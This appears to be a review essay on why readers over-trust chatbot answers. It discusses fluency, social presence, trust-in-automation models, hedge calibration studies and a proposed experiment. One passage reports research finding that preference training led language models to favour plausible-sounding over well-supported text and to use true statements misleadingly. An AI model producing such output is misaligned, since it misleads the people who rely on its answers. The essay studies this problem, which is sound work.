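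The second experiment also left out two questions from the first. The researchers dropped one about wolves because people had found its answers less credible than the answers to other questions. They also dropped one about how many bones the human body has, for which people in the chat and voice groups had rated the accurate answer slightly lower than the faulty one. Dropping odd questions is reasonable, but the result may depend on which questions remain.

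### Ease of processing or a sense of company

After rating all the answers, participants used seven-point scales to report how easy the information was to understand, how much they felt they were interacting with an intelligent being (psychologists call this social presence), and how much they enjoyed it.

| Average rating | Voice | Typed chat | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of processing, experiment 1 | 5.61 | 5.95 | 5.97 |
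| Ease of processing, experiment 2 | 5.45 | 5.77 | 5.90 |
| Social presence, experiment 1 | 3.41 | 3.72 | 2.49 |
| Social presence, experiment 2 | 3.26 | 3.53 | 2.56 |
| Enjoyment, experiment 1 | 4.60 | 4.96 | 5.24 |
| Enjoyment, experiment 2 | 4.32 | 4.99 | 4.53 |

People found the chat and the encyclopedia about equally easy to process, so ease can't explain any extra credibility the chat had. They found the voice hardest to process but believed it most in the first experiment. If people simply took ease as a sign of truth, they would have believed the voice least. Social presence fits the results better, because it was about a point higher for both conversational formats than for the encyclopedia.

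Within the experiments, people who found the information easier to process also tended to find it more credible. The processing fluency account predicts this, but people's judgments of credibility could instead affect how easy they say the text was to process. Someone who notices that the advice about the wolf makes no sense may say afterwards that the text was hard to understand.

The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of the format ran through each of these feelings. The estimate for one feeling is

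indirect effect = a × b

where a is how much the format changes the feeling, and b is how much credibility rises with each extra point of the feeling among people who saw the same format. In the first experiment, the two conversational formats averaged about 1.1 points more social presence than the encyclopedia and about 0.2 points less ease. Suppose, as an invented example, that b is 0.1 for social presence and 0.5 for ease. The sense of company would then raise credibility by 0.11 points, and the difficulty of processing would lower it by 0.10, so the two would almost cancel out.

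Anderl and colleagues think something like this happened. In their analysis, social presence raised credibility, and the lower ease of the conversational formats reduced it. But accounting for all the feelings hardly changed the direct effect of the format. Most of the advantage of conversation over the encyclopedia therefore remains unexplained, even if social presence contributed to it.

Anderl and colleagues consider the explanation that people apply the rules of human conversation to chatbots. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation expect each other to try to be truthful. A reader of an encyclopedia might not have this expectation, because she doesn't feel that anyone is speaking. This explanation is close to the version of the authority account in which readers judge whoever seems to be talking in a passage, but it requires the speaker only to seem honest, not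 expert.

Saving effort explains little here. Participants reported putting about as much mental effort into the task in every format. The researchers excluded the roughly 7% who admitted looking up facts online during the experiments, and this share didn't differ reliably between formats. People may misreport both their effort and their lookups.

The experiments are also limited in how well they can compare ease with social presence. The researchers measured both feelings but manipulated neither, so something they didn't measure could have raised social presence and credibility together. They suggest testing ease with a font that is harder to read, and social presence with a more mechanical voice. Changing the font would test only perceptual ease, so a test of fluent wording would have to change the wording too.

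Participants also only watched someone else's conversation, and all three formats used shortened encyclopedia prose without conversational phrases such as "Great question!" Anderl and colleagues expect the effect of conversation to be larger in real use. But they also cite an experiment by Huschens and colleagues that found no difference in credibility between Wikipedia, ChatGPT and plain text when the conversational side of ChatGPT was less noticeable.

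### Fabricated summaries that read as well as true ones

Fluent false text is a problem if readers treat polish as a sign of truth. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "Fluency Trap" in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. They argue that polish used to be a reliable signal because writing well took education and editing. Language models make polish almost effortless, but readers may go on trusting it as though it still took that work.

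The researchers asked 81 people to read three short summaries, one each about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and to rate them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true. The researchers had invented the others, which mentioned things like a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China and a molecule called "Theanine-B". The invented summaries matched the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style. The researchers excluded people who said they were experts in the subjects.

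Each person read one summary with no label, one with a banner labeling it as AI-generated, and one beside a panel showing how many of its claims had been verified.

| Average rating | Fabricated summaries | True summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| AI banner | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Verification panel | 3.93 | 8.08 |

Without a label, people rated the fabricated summaries half a point higher than the true ones, but the difference wasn't reliable (p = 0.43). Zhang and colleagues say this confirms the Fluency Trap. The result suggests people were poor at telling true summaries from false ones, but it can't show that polish was the cause, because every summary was equally polished. Someone who knows nothing about ancient China couldn't tell from clumsy notes whether the Hua Dynasty existed, either. To find out whether polish made people more likely to believe a false summary, the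 researchers would have needed a rougher version of it.

Even the evidence that people were poor at telling fabrications from true summaries is weaker than it looks. The unlabelled fabrications were about silk and matcha, while the unlabelled true summary was about quantum computing, and different people read them. Many people find quantum computing strange, so they may have doubted a true summary of it more than a false story about tea. If the three groups were the same size, 54 people rated an unlabelled fabrication and 27 rated the unlabelled true summary. A rough calculation from those numbers gives a 95% interval for the difference, from fabrications scoring about two thirds of a standard deviation higher to a quarter of a standard deviation lower. The experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest ability to spot fabrications.

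Some participants said the writing style influenced them. One found the summaries "believable and well written", and another judged them by how the text flowed. These comments are the study's most direct evidence that readers use polished writing as a cue for what to believe, although people don't always know why they believe something.

Zhang and colleagues argue that AI labels make people distrust true text, citing experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which labelled news headlines seemed less accurate even when they were true. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, however, true summaries scored higher with the banner (6.70) than without it (5.78). The topic may also explain this difference, since the banner appeared on true summaries about silk and matcha.

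The panel had a much larger effect, but the researchers had preset it to show full verification for every true summary and none for the fabricated ones. They also tested the automatic scoring method they had designed for such a panel on 200 answers from a language model. Its AUC for separating sound answers from fabricated ones was 0.535, barely better than guessing. If people trusted a live panel as much as the perfect one, it could make overreliance worse by marking false answers as verified. Readers in the experiment by Ding and colleagues trusted even random citations.

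### Easier answers that persuaded people less

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, measured the length and readability of every answer their chatbot gave, although they hadn't set out to test either. They told 407 people in the UK about Harborview, an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended a large budget for the project's risks, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

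The assistant gave everyone the same counterarguments but presented them in four ways, combining a neutral or warm tone with a general or tailored explanation. Warm answers praised the question and added emojis. Tailored explanations used analogies and terms from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

The researchers scored how easy the answers were to read with the Flesch formula:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

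Higher scores mean easier text. A passage that averages 20 words per sentence scores about 60 if its words average 1.5 syllables and about 17 if they average 2.

| Assistant | Words per answer | Reading ease | Fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approving to rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, general | 98 | 26 | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 119 | 40 | 4.4 points | 54% |
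| Warm, general | 98 | 34 | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 119 | 44 | 8.2 points | 56% |

The answers that were hardest to read lowered confidence in the experts the most. The processing fluency account would predict the opposite if nothing else had changed, but tone and tailoring changed along with readability. Neither length nor readability reliably predicted the change in confidence when added to the statistical model (p = 0.38 and 0.22, respectively). Among people who had talked to the same version of the assistant, those who got longer or easier answers weren't reliably more or less persuaded either.

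This result doesn't contradict the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people believe longer explanations more, because their explanations varied far more in length than Yazan and colleagues' answers did. All four versions were also fairly hard to read on the Flesch scale, where scores below 50 usually count as difficult. Readers may not notice the difference between difficult and slightly less difficult text.

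The Flesch formula also can't measure how easy a text feels. It counts sentences, words and syllables, so shuffling the words in a sentence leaves the score unchanged. An analogy from a reader's own job could make an argument much easier for her to understand without changing its score. Yazan and colleagues didn't ask participants how easy the answers were to read.

The researchers offer several untested reasons why warmth and tailoring each made the assistant less persuasive. Praise and personal references may have made people suspect that it was trying to persuade them. Emojis may have made it seem less competent. The background references added words but no arguments about the budget, and irrelevant information can weaken the effect of relevant information. The researchers also suggest that personal references may have suited a warm assistant but clashed with a neutral one, which could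 explain why warmth and tailoring together persuaded people better than either did alone.

If length alone persuaded people, irrelevant detail should have done no harm. Yazan and colleagues instead cite research by Hackenburg and colleagues in which language models' arguments were more persuasive when they contained more information. On this view, long answers convince people because they contain more information, which would fit the idea that readers treat reasons as evidence.

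The assistant's style changed how confident people felt but had no detectable effect on what they decided. Of those who had approved the budget, 57% rejected it after the conversation, and the rate was similar for all four versions. Only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. These switches aren't overreliance, because neither the experts nor the assistant had a right answer. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered the decision without talking to the assistant, so it's unclear how many people would have switched anyway.

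Other evidence on warmth is also mixed. Greetings barely raised reliance in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, but GPT-4.5 was more persuasive when it flattered people in the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied. Yazan and colleagues cite their earlier study, *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which found that warmth made people somewhat more likely to accept a chatbot's answers, mainly when they were uncertain. Participants in the Harborview experiment knew nothing about the city, but a wrong decision would have had no consequences for them, so they may not have minded being uncertain.

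The neutral assistant already scored 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, and perhaps adding emojis to a chatbot that people already find friendly has little further effect. The sense that someone is there, which Anderl and colleagues measured, may depend more on having a conversation at all than on a warm tone.

### Readable and faithful translations

A more readable version of a text can leave out part of the original. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice. They showed 306 people a supposed translation system, TransLingo, that appeared to translate an English text into Chinese and back into English, though the researchers had prepared all the texts in advance. Participants saw the original beside the final English version and rated the translation's quality against the original from 1 to 7.

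ChatGPT wrote one version of each translation to be easy to read, and a researcher edited the other by hand to restore content that ChatGPT had dropped or simplified. The originals were either simple stories or passages from the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, whose sentences averaged 72 words in the English translation that the researchers used.

The researchers measured how much of the original survived by dividing the number of content words the two texts shared by the number of distinct content words in the two texts combined. For example, if each text has 10 distinct content words and they share 5, the overlap is 5/15, or about 0.33.

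| Original text and version | Gain in Flesch reading ease | Overlap with the original | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story, easy version | 14 | 0.38 | 5.27 |
| Simple story, faithful version | 5 | 0.71 | 5.85 |
| Marcus Aurelius, easy version | 70 | 0.14 | 5.21 |
| Marcus Aurelius, faithful version | 56 | 0.45 | 5.23 |

People preferred the faithful version of the simple stories, although the easy version was easier to read. For Marcus Aurelius, they rated the two versions almost equally, even though the easy version shared far fewer words with the original. Trust in TransLingo, rated from 0 to 10, followed the same pattern. The faithful version raised trust from 6.70 to 7.43 for the simple stories, but there was no reliable difference for Marcus Aurelius (6.73 and 6.57).

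The checking rule offers one explanation. Comparing a long philosophical sentence with its paraphrase takes much more work than comparing two short stories, which anyone can do in a minute. Participants may have stopped comparing and judged by overall impression, which was good in both cases. Mao and colleagues call this an "evaluability gap", because people had the evidence in front of them but couldn't easily use it.

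Ease of reading might also have raised ratings of the easy version of Marcus Aurelius by about as much as the missing content lowered them. The experiment can't rule this out because nobody rated how easy the versions felt or how much content seemed to be missing. Both versions were also much easier than the original, so readers may not have noticed the difference in ease between them.

The comparison between versions wasn't randomised, either. The researchers tested the easy and faithful versions in separate periods between August 2023 and February 2025, when many people were getting used to AI, so later participants may have judged a translation system by different standards. There were only two texts of each kind, and the simple stories differed from the Marcus Aurelius passages in genre and length as well as difficulty. Quality ratings also don't directly measure belief, since someone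 can think a translation is good without believing what it says.

Mao and colleagues also describe research in which fluency made a clearer difference. Martindale and Carpuat found that people reacted strongly to machine translations that read badly, but much less to smooth ones that missed some of the meaning. This supports the idea that readers take rough wording as a sign of errors, so polished wording could lead to overreliance just by removing that sign.

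None of these experiments changed only how easy a chatbot's answer was to read. The closest evidence, which Mao and colleagues cite, is research on companies' financial disclosures. More readable disclosures made readers more confident because the text felt easier to process. But readers may take a company's choice to write clearly as a sign of honesty, as they may have done with the eBay sellers who wrote legible pages.

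### Articles passed from one AI system to another

Text that AI systems have rewritten many times can become more polished while losing much of its evidence. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied this by giving a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and asking it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They repeated this 100 times, giving the model only the latest version each time, then asked it to rewrite the text for a human reader.

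One text was a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. The researchers tracked 26 of its details, including names, dates, percentages, quotations and hedges. After 100 steps, the article was about 50 words long and kept about nine of those details. The city's name always remained. Quotations, percentages and hedges were among the first details lost, so a remark that the budget was "likely to increase" could lose the word "likely".

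The researchers also wrote ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and rated their assertiveness from 0 to 10. The versions scored between 2.4 and 7.2 at the start and close to 4.4 at the end of the chain. The model had made the tentative ones firmer and the most assertive ones milder, so they all sounded moderately confident.

A balanced discussion of data privacy also lost points of view, from three at the start to fewer than one on average at the end. All the copies initially acknowledged that every approach has drawbacks, but only 59% did at the end. Numbered lists and words such as "framework" became more common, which made a disagreement between people look like a tidy analysis of a problem.

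Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text to read either the original or the version from the end of the chain. Overall, people who read the rewritten texts found them more credible and more polished, but remembered facts less accurately, saw less balance and felt less emotion.

The chain had removed most of the evidence from the rewritten texts, so added evidence can't explain why they seemed more credible. Their polish may explain it, and so may the loss of hedges, since people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues also believed answers more when the answers sounded surer. A shorter text also gives readers fewer claims to doubt. Because polish, hedging and length changed together, the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Higher credibility also doesn't show that readers accepted false claims.

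A researcher could separate these explanations by shortening the library article to 50 words by hand, once with its hedges and once without, and comparing both versions with the one from the end of the chain.

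## Whether fluency adds a mechanism to research on decision aids

Psychologists and engineers studied how people rely on autopilots, alarms and diagnostic programs long before chatbots existed, and their models contain little about how a machine words its messages. If fluent wording makes people accept wrong answers only by changing how much they trust a chatbot or how likely they think an error is, researchers can add it to the old models as another input, but they will need a new mechanism if it works in some other way.

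### What the older models contain

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See combine many earlier studies into one model. A person's trust in a machine depends on what she learns by using it, reading its display or hearing about it from others. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that "an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Her intention to rely on the machine depends on her trust, her workload, her confidence in her own ability, the risk she sees and the effort of switching the machine on. Even if she intends to rely on it, a practical obstacle such as a lack of time can stop her.

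People's trust in automation changes as they experience how reliable it is. Lee and See describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which operators controlled an industrial process with the help of automatic controllers. A fault lowered trust most at the start, and its effect faded gradually. An equation that modeled these changes over time accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. Operators who were confident in themselves and distrusted the automation tended to take manual control.

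Self-confidence also affects how people react to mistakes. In a study of a navigation aid for drivers, errors reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. A heavier workload leaves less time for monitoring. People whose only task was to monitor a highly reliable system noticed almost all of its failures, while people who also had several other tasks noticed fewer.

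*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) proposed that cognitive, social and motivational processes lead people to use automated aids too much or too little. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reported three further studies. Lee and See note that the motivational part of the framework covers the effort people expect to make, so this research already included the idea of saved effort. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review emphasised how people divide their attention.

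Lee and See's model has no separate term for wording. The closest is the box for "interface features", which affect what people believe about the machine.

### Why the models could leave wording out

Many decision aids used one fixed message for each kind of alert, much as a smoke alarm makes the same noise for a fire as for burnt toast. Since the message gave no clue about whether a particular alert was correct, how much people should have trusted it depended on how often the aid was right.

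A chatbot can word every answer differently, so the wording could be a clue. Bayes' rule gives its value:

odds that this answer is right = odds that the system is right × P(wording | right) / P(wording | wrong)

The final ratio compares how often this wording appears in right answers and in wrong ones. For a fixed message, the ratio is 1 and can be left out.

In the earlier example of a human adviser and a chatbot that are both right 70% of the time, the ratio for a confident answer is about 2.7 for the adviser (80% / 30%) and 1 for the chatbot. A reader who treats the chatbot's tone like the adviser's could know exactly how often the chatbot is right and still believe its answers too readily. A model that includes only the system's reliability can't represent this mistake.

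### What is different about a chatbot's wording

Zhang and colleagues base their idea of a Fluency Trap on costly signalling theory, which economists and biologists developed independently. On this theory, a signal is trustworthy if the burden of faking it outweighs the benefit. Suppose that the trust an author gains from polished writing is worth 10 units of effort, and that polishing takes an expert 4 units and anyone else 15. Only experts will polish their writing, so readers can treat polish as a sign of expertise, which economists call a separating equilibrium. If a chatbot removes almost all of the effort, everyone produces polished text and polish no longer distinguishes experts from others, which is called a pooling equilibrium.

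Fluent wording can also make it harder for people to learn from a machine's mistakes. In Lee and See's model, trust falls when people notice a fault. Suppose a chatbot gets 30 of 100 answers wrong, and a user notices 15 of the errors when the text is clumsy but only 6 when it is smooth. She will think the chatbot is right 85% of the time in the first case and 94% in the second, when the true figure is 70%. This would be a large effect, but it needs no new mechanism, because the wording only hides evidence already covered by Lee and See's model.

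Chatbots also give reasons for wrong answers, and people in the experiments on explanations found these about as convincing as the reasons for right ones. Training on human preferences may strengthen this tendency. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Liang and colleagues which found that such training made language models favour plausible-sounding text over well-supported text and use true statements misleadingly, as the explained answer to the DNA question does.

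### Whether hedges track correctness

These arguments depend on a chatbot's wording being a poor guide to its accuracy. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They had online workers rate how confident thousands of sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, and trained a small program to predict the ratings. They then used the program to score language models' answers to SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, counting a refusal to answer as zero confidence. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the scores separated correct from incorrect answers no better than guessing.

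| Model | AUC, question asked normally | AUC, model told to hedge when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The wording of GPT-5's ordinary answers gave no indication of which were right. When the researchers asked for a numerical confidence instead, the AUC rose to 0.72, so the model could partly separate its right and wrong answers even though its wording didn't reflect this. GPT-5-mini did much better, but only on SimpleQA, and its AUC was 0.54 and 0.57 on two other sets of questions.

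Instructions to hedge when unsure improved the AUC for every model in the table, but users rarely add them. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. The scores also use average ratings of how confident a phrase sounds, and readers disagree about this. Tao and colleagues suggest that one reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence and another 70%.

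A model might use hedging phrases in its own way but consistently, so that regular users could learn how much confidence its "I think" indicates. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when unsure. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they asked the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing each phrase.

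The researchers averaged the confidence that went with each phrase on one set of questions, then used that average to predict confidence on new questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 for questions of the same kind and by 0.12 to 0.29 for other kinds. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Someone who learned what "I think" meant in GPT-5's answers about history could therefore misread it in answers about science.

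The models ranked phrases in a fairly similar order across question sets, but mainly because sentences without a hedge were at the top. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation between rankings was 0.86 with unhedged sentences included and 0.39 without them. The presence of a hedge therefore mattered more than its wording. The study compares wording with the consistency of a model's answers, not their correctness, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

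Language models can express uncertainty poorly even when they are given the relevant numbers. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood. Each model chose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the estimate was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for matching likelihood phrases to the size of the numbers, but only 0.37 for certainty, where no other model scored above 0.40. Stating the relevant statistics in the prompt didn't help.

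The low certainty scores may exaggerate the problem. The simulated estimates never had a standard deviation above about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would have been an odd description of any of them. The score still penalised models that never used it. With a different measure of uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.57. The experiment also gave the models their numbers, so it doesn't test whether they can detect errors in their own answers.

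### Whether length tracks correctness

Readers who take a long answer as a sign of accuracy also seem to be using a poor clue. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 34 language models 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. The models answered once on their own and once with a report another system had compiled from a radiology reference source. The researchers measured length in tokens, the pieces of words that models process.

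| | Median length, right answers | Median length, wrong answers | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 280 | 256 | 0.04 |
| Model with the report | 660 | 668 | −0.004 |

Cliff's delta is the chance that a random right answer is longer than a random wrong one, minus the chance that it is shorter. Converting it to an AUC takes one step:

AUC = (1 + delta) / 2

The AUC is therefore 0.52 without the report and 0.498 with it, so choosing the longer of two answers is about as good as tossing a coin. But these figures pool answers from 34 models, and someone who uses only one model might find a stronger connection.

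Length was a slightly better clue for comparing the two ways of answering. Answers written with the report were more than twice as long, and the average share of models that got a question right rose from 74% to 81%. But the extra length came with relevant evidence from the report. Someone who favored longer answers would choose well between the two systems but badly between two answers from the same system.

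Agreement among models was a much better clue. Without the report, a median of 88% of the models chose the most popular answer when it was right, compared with 56% when it was wrong. Asking several chatbots could therefore help a user find errors, though not all of them. On four occasions, one without the report and three with it, at least 80% of the models agreed and fewer than 40% were right.

So an answer's wording and length can fail to reflect its accuracy, as the case for a new mechanism requires. But the wording varies little in how confident it sounds, because models rarely express certainty or doubt unless the prompt asks for it, as Zhou and colleagues found. A chatbot that almost always sounds sure resembles a smoke alarm in its nearly constant tone, but readers have spent their lives learning from other people what a confident sentence means, which they have not done with a beep.

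### What researchers already knew about wording

Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, gave written advice with explanations decades before ChatGPT. In the 1990s, Ye and Johnson studied how such explanations affected users, and Dijkstra studied agreement with an expert system's wrong advice. So machines gave persuasive reasons, and people accepted machines' errors, before language models existed. But an expert system typically built its explanation from the rules it had applied, while a language model can argue for almost any conclusion it is given, as ChatGPT did when Si and colleagues asked it to defend both sides of a claim.

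Researchers had also varied how sure a computer sounded. Lee and See describe work by Nass and Lee in which people with dominant personalities tended to prefer a computer that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive people tended to prefer "Perhaps you should do this". They also mention Miller's idea of computer etiquette, that a machine should follow the social rules that fit its role and the situation. Parasuraman and Miller later studied etiquette in automation. This work treats wording as an influence on people's attitude to a machine, without giving it a separate mechanism for affecting reliance.

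Much of the fluency account also fits Lee and See's model, in which information affects trust through reasoning, comparison with familiar things and feelings. Ease of reading is a feeling, so a defender of the old model could say that it raises trust, which raises reliance. Peng and Feng (2026) make a similar proposal in *When fluency outpaces provenance*. They suggest that people may mistake coherence, detail and a confident tone in health advice for good evidence, and that a list of citations may prompt them to stop checking. Their paper is a conceptual analysis, and they point out that nobody has tested their model.

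However, trust in the system as a whole can't be the only route. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Spearing and colleagues in which warnings about AI's fallibility lowered people's general trust in the system but didn't make them rely less on particular misleading articles. People in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also often adopted answers from an adviser they had rated as unreliable.

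The old model could account for this. Lee and See distinguish trust in a whole system from trust in one of its parts, and describe experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller didn't lower trust in similar, independent controllers. Perhaps people can likewise trust one answer and not another. Fluency would then raise trust in the answer while trust in the chatbot stayed low. But trust in an answer may mean nothing more than believing it, and then saying that trust causes acceptance explains very little.

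Researchers could test whether fluency is a separate mechanism by comparing people who agree on how credible the source is, how likely an error is and how hard the answer is to check, but who differ in how easy they find it to read. If fluency only influences these judgments, these people should accept the answer equally often. If it is a separate mechanism, those who find the answer easier to read will accept it more often. The distinction also matters for remedies, because accurate information about a chatbot's error rate should correct a mistaken judgment but may do little against a feeling of ease that people mistake for truth.

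### The four accounts side by side

The table compares what each account implies for a wrong answer.

| | Saved effort | Deference to authority | Anchoring | Processing fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why people accept it | Checking seems to cost more than it is worth | It sounds like an expert's answer | They saw it before judging for themselves | It was easy to take in, so it seems true |
| Nearest term in Lee and See's model | Workload and effort | Trust | None | Interface features |
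| Effect of "I'm not sure" | Less acceptance if an error now seems likely enough to check for | Less acceptance | None | None, unless it makes the answer harder to read |
| Effect of adding reasons | More acceptance if they take longer to check | More acceptance, even if the reasons are irrelevant | More acceptance if the reasons fit the answer | More acceptance only if the answer becomes easier to take in |
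| Effect of simpler words | Less acceptance if errors become easier to find | Less acceptance if the answer sounds less expert | None | More acceptance |
| Effect of paying for accuracy | Less acceptance where people can check | Little | Little | Little |
| Result that is hardest to explain | Long explanations raised people's confidence even when they had nothing to decide | People believed a chatbot more than an encyclopedia they trusted more | A hedge sharply reduced reliance on a visible answer | People believed spoken answers more, although they found them harder to take in |

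Several accounts could be right at once. For example, a reader might begin from the chatbot's answer, take its tone as a sign of expertise and decide that checking isn't worth the effort. The accounts can also predict opposite effects, as they do for simpler words, so an experiment may show no effect of wording because two effects cancel out.

### A regression with a separate term for ease

A statistical model can turn the question of a separate mechanism into a question about one number. The following model is a proposal and doesn't come from any published study:

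log odds of accepting = b₀ + b₁ × ease + b₂ × checking cost + b₃ × source credibility + b₄ × prior answer

The odds of accepting are the chance that a person accepts an answer divided by the chance that she doesn't. Ease is how easy she finds the answer to take in, from 1 to 7. Checking time is the number of minutes a check would take, and source credibility is how much the author seems to know. The prior answer is 1 if she would have given the same answer without help and 0 otherwise. A full analysis would also allow for differences between people and between questions, since some people accept nearly everything and some wrong answers are especially tempting.

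The fluency account is right only if b₁ is above zero with the other terms in the model. If b₁ is 0.2, each extra point of ease multiplies the odds of accepting an answer by about 1.22, which would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to 55%. Researchers should fit the model separately to right and wrong answers. A similar positive b₁ for both would mean that ease makes people accept more right and wrong answers alike, as polished wording does in the 100-answer example.

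Asking participants for their prior answer could weaken anchoring, so it is better to ask a separate group the same questions without a chatbot. The share of that group who give the chatbot's answer can replace each participant's prior answer in the analysis.

Even a well-fitted model could give a misleading b₁. Suppose fluency is an input to trust, so that ease makes an author seem knowledgeable and people accept answers from authors who seem knowledgeable. If ease affects acceptance only through this credibility, b₁ will be zero even though changing the wording changes what people accept. Researchers therefore need to estimate the model without credibility, to find the total effect of ease, and again with credibility, to see how much of that effect remains.

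Imperfect ratings cause the opposite error. Suppose that only credibility affects how inclined people are to accept an answer, that ease and credibility have a correlation of 0.5, and that 60% of the variation in credibility ratings reflects real differences while the rest is noise. In a simple linear model with every variable on the same scale, the coefficient on ease is 0.50 before controlling for rated credibility and about 0.24 afterwards, although ease has no true effect. A positive b₁ could therefore result entirely from poor measurement of credibility.

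Control variables also can't help if believing a text makes people rate it as easier to read. Researchers would have to vary how easy the text is to read themselves and assign the versions at random.

### An experiment that could separate the accounts

An experiment could show people the same claims in easy or hard wording, combined with high or low stated confidence and a quick or slow way of checking. Here is how the wrong answer to the DNA question could look:

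| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Ease | Four. Four DNA letters in a row stand for one amino acid. | Four. A deoxyribonucleic acid tetranucleotide constitutes the codon for one amino acid. |
| Stated confidence | I'm certain. | I'm not certain. |
| Checking cost | A link to a page with the relevant sentence highlighted | A link to a long chapter without highlighting |

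Both answers have 12 words, make the same claim and give no further reasons, so neither length nor evidence can explain a difference between them. Combining the three features gives eight versions of each answer. Each participant would judge a mix of all eight, because ease is relative, but would see each question only once. In each version, half of the answers would be right.

Participants would decide whether to accept each answer and receive a small payment for each correct decision. A separate group would rate how easy each version felt to read and how much its author seemed to know, so that the ratings and decisions could not influence each other.

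Researchers would then use a notice to test whether people discount the feeling of ease once they know its source. The notice could read, "An editing program chose the wording of this answer at random. It makes some answers easier to read and others harder, and it doesn't check any facts." A notice that mentioned only easier wording would be less suitable because it wouldn't explain why the technical version feels difficult. A comparison group would see a notice of the same length about something irrelevant, such as how long the program stores each answer.

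If people treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, the editing notice should shrink the effect of easy versus hard wording but leave the effects of stated confidence and the effort of checking unchanged. The notice could have the same result if people are judging the author instead. Someone who takes technical words as a sign of expertise would learn from the notice that a program chose them, and would no longer have reason to be impressed. The notice alone therefore can't distinguish the fluency account from the authority account.

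A second notice could solve this by giving a false explanation that doesn't involve the author. All participants would hear quiet music, and one group would read that it makes some sentences feel easier to take in and others harder. This would give them a reason to ignore the feeling but not to change their opinion of whoever wrote the answer. The researchers would have to tell participants the truth afterwards.

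| Account | Easy compared with hard wording | Certain compared with uncertain | Quick compared with slow check | Editing notice | Music notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved effort | Little difference | More acceptance if a check no longer seems worthwhile | Fewer wrong answers accepted | No change | No change |
| Deference to authority | Less acceptance if technical words impress | More acceptance | Little difference | Smaller effect of wording | No change |
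| Anchoring | No difference | No difference | Little difference | No change | No change |
| Processing fluency | More acceptance | No difference | Little difference | Smaller effect of wording | Smaller effect of wording |

The music notice could also reveal two effects that cancel. Suppose ease makes people accept the plain version 5 percentage points more often, and sounding expert does the same for the technical version. Without a notice, people would accept the two versions equally often, and researchers might conclude that wording doesn't matter. If the music notice removed the effect of ease, people would accept the technical version 5 points more often than the plain one.

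Both notices might fail. Warnings about usernames didn't stop people from trusting eBay sellers with easy names, and some participants may not believe the story about the music. If the wording still mattered under both notices, the cause could be ease that people failed to discount or something else about the simpler words. The researchers should therefore ask participants at the end whether they believed the notice. They should also include a few sentences in hard-to-read colours, where earlier work found an effect of ease, to check that the notice can reduce that effect.

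The experiment would have to be large. The effect of easy-to-read colours in the study by Reber and Schwarz, 0.13 standard deviations, corresponds to about 5 percentage points when people accept half of the answers. About 3,100 judgements are needed for the usual 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between easy and hard wording. Detecting that a notice removes the difference takes four times as many, about 12,500, because it requires comparing two uncertain differences. With three notices (editing, music and the irrelevant one), the total is about 18,800 judgements of wrong answers. If each person judged 16 wrong answers and 16 right ones, the experiment would need almost 1,200 people, and probably more, because judgements by the same person aren't independent.
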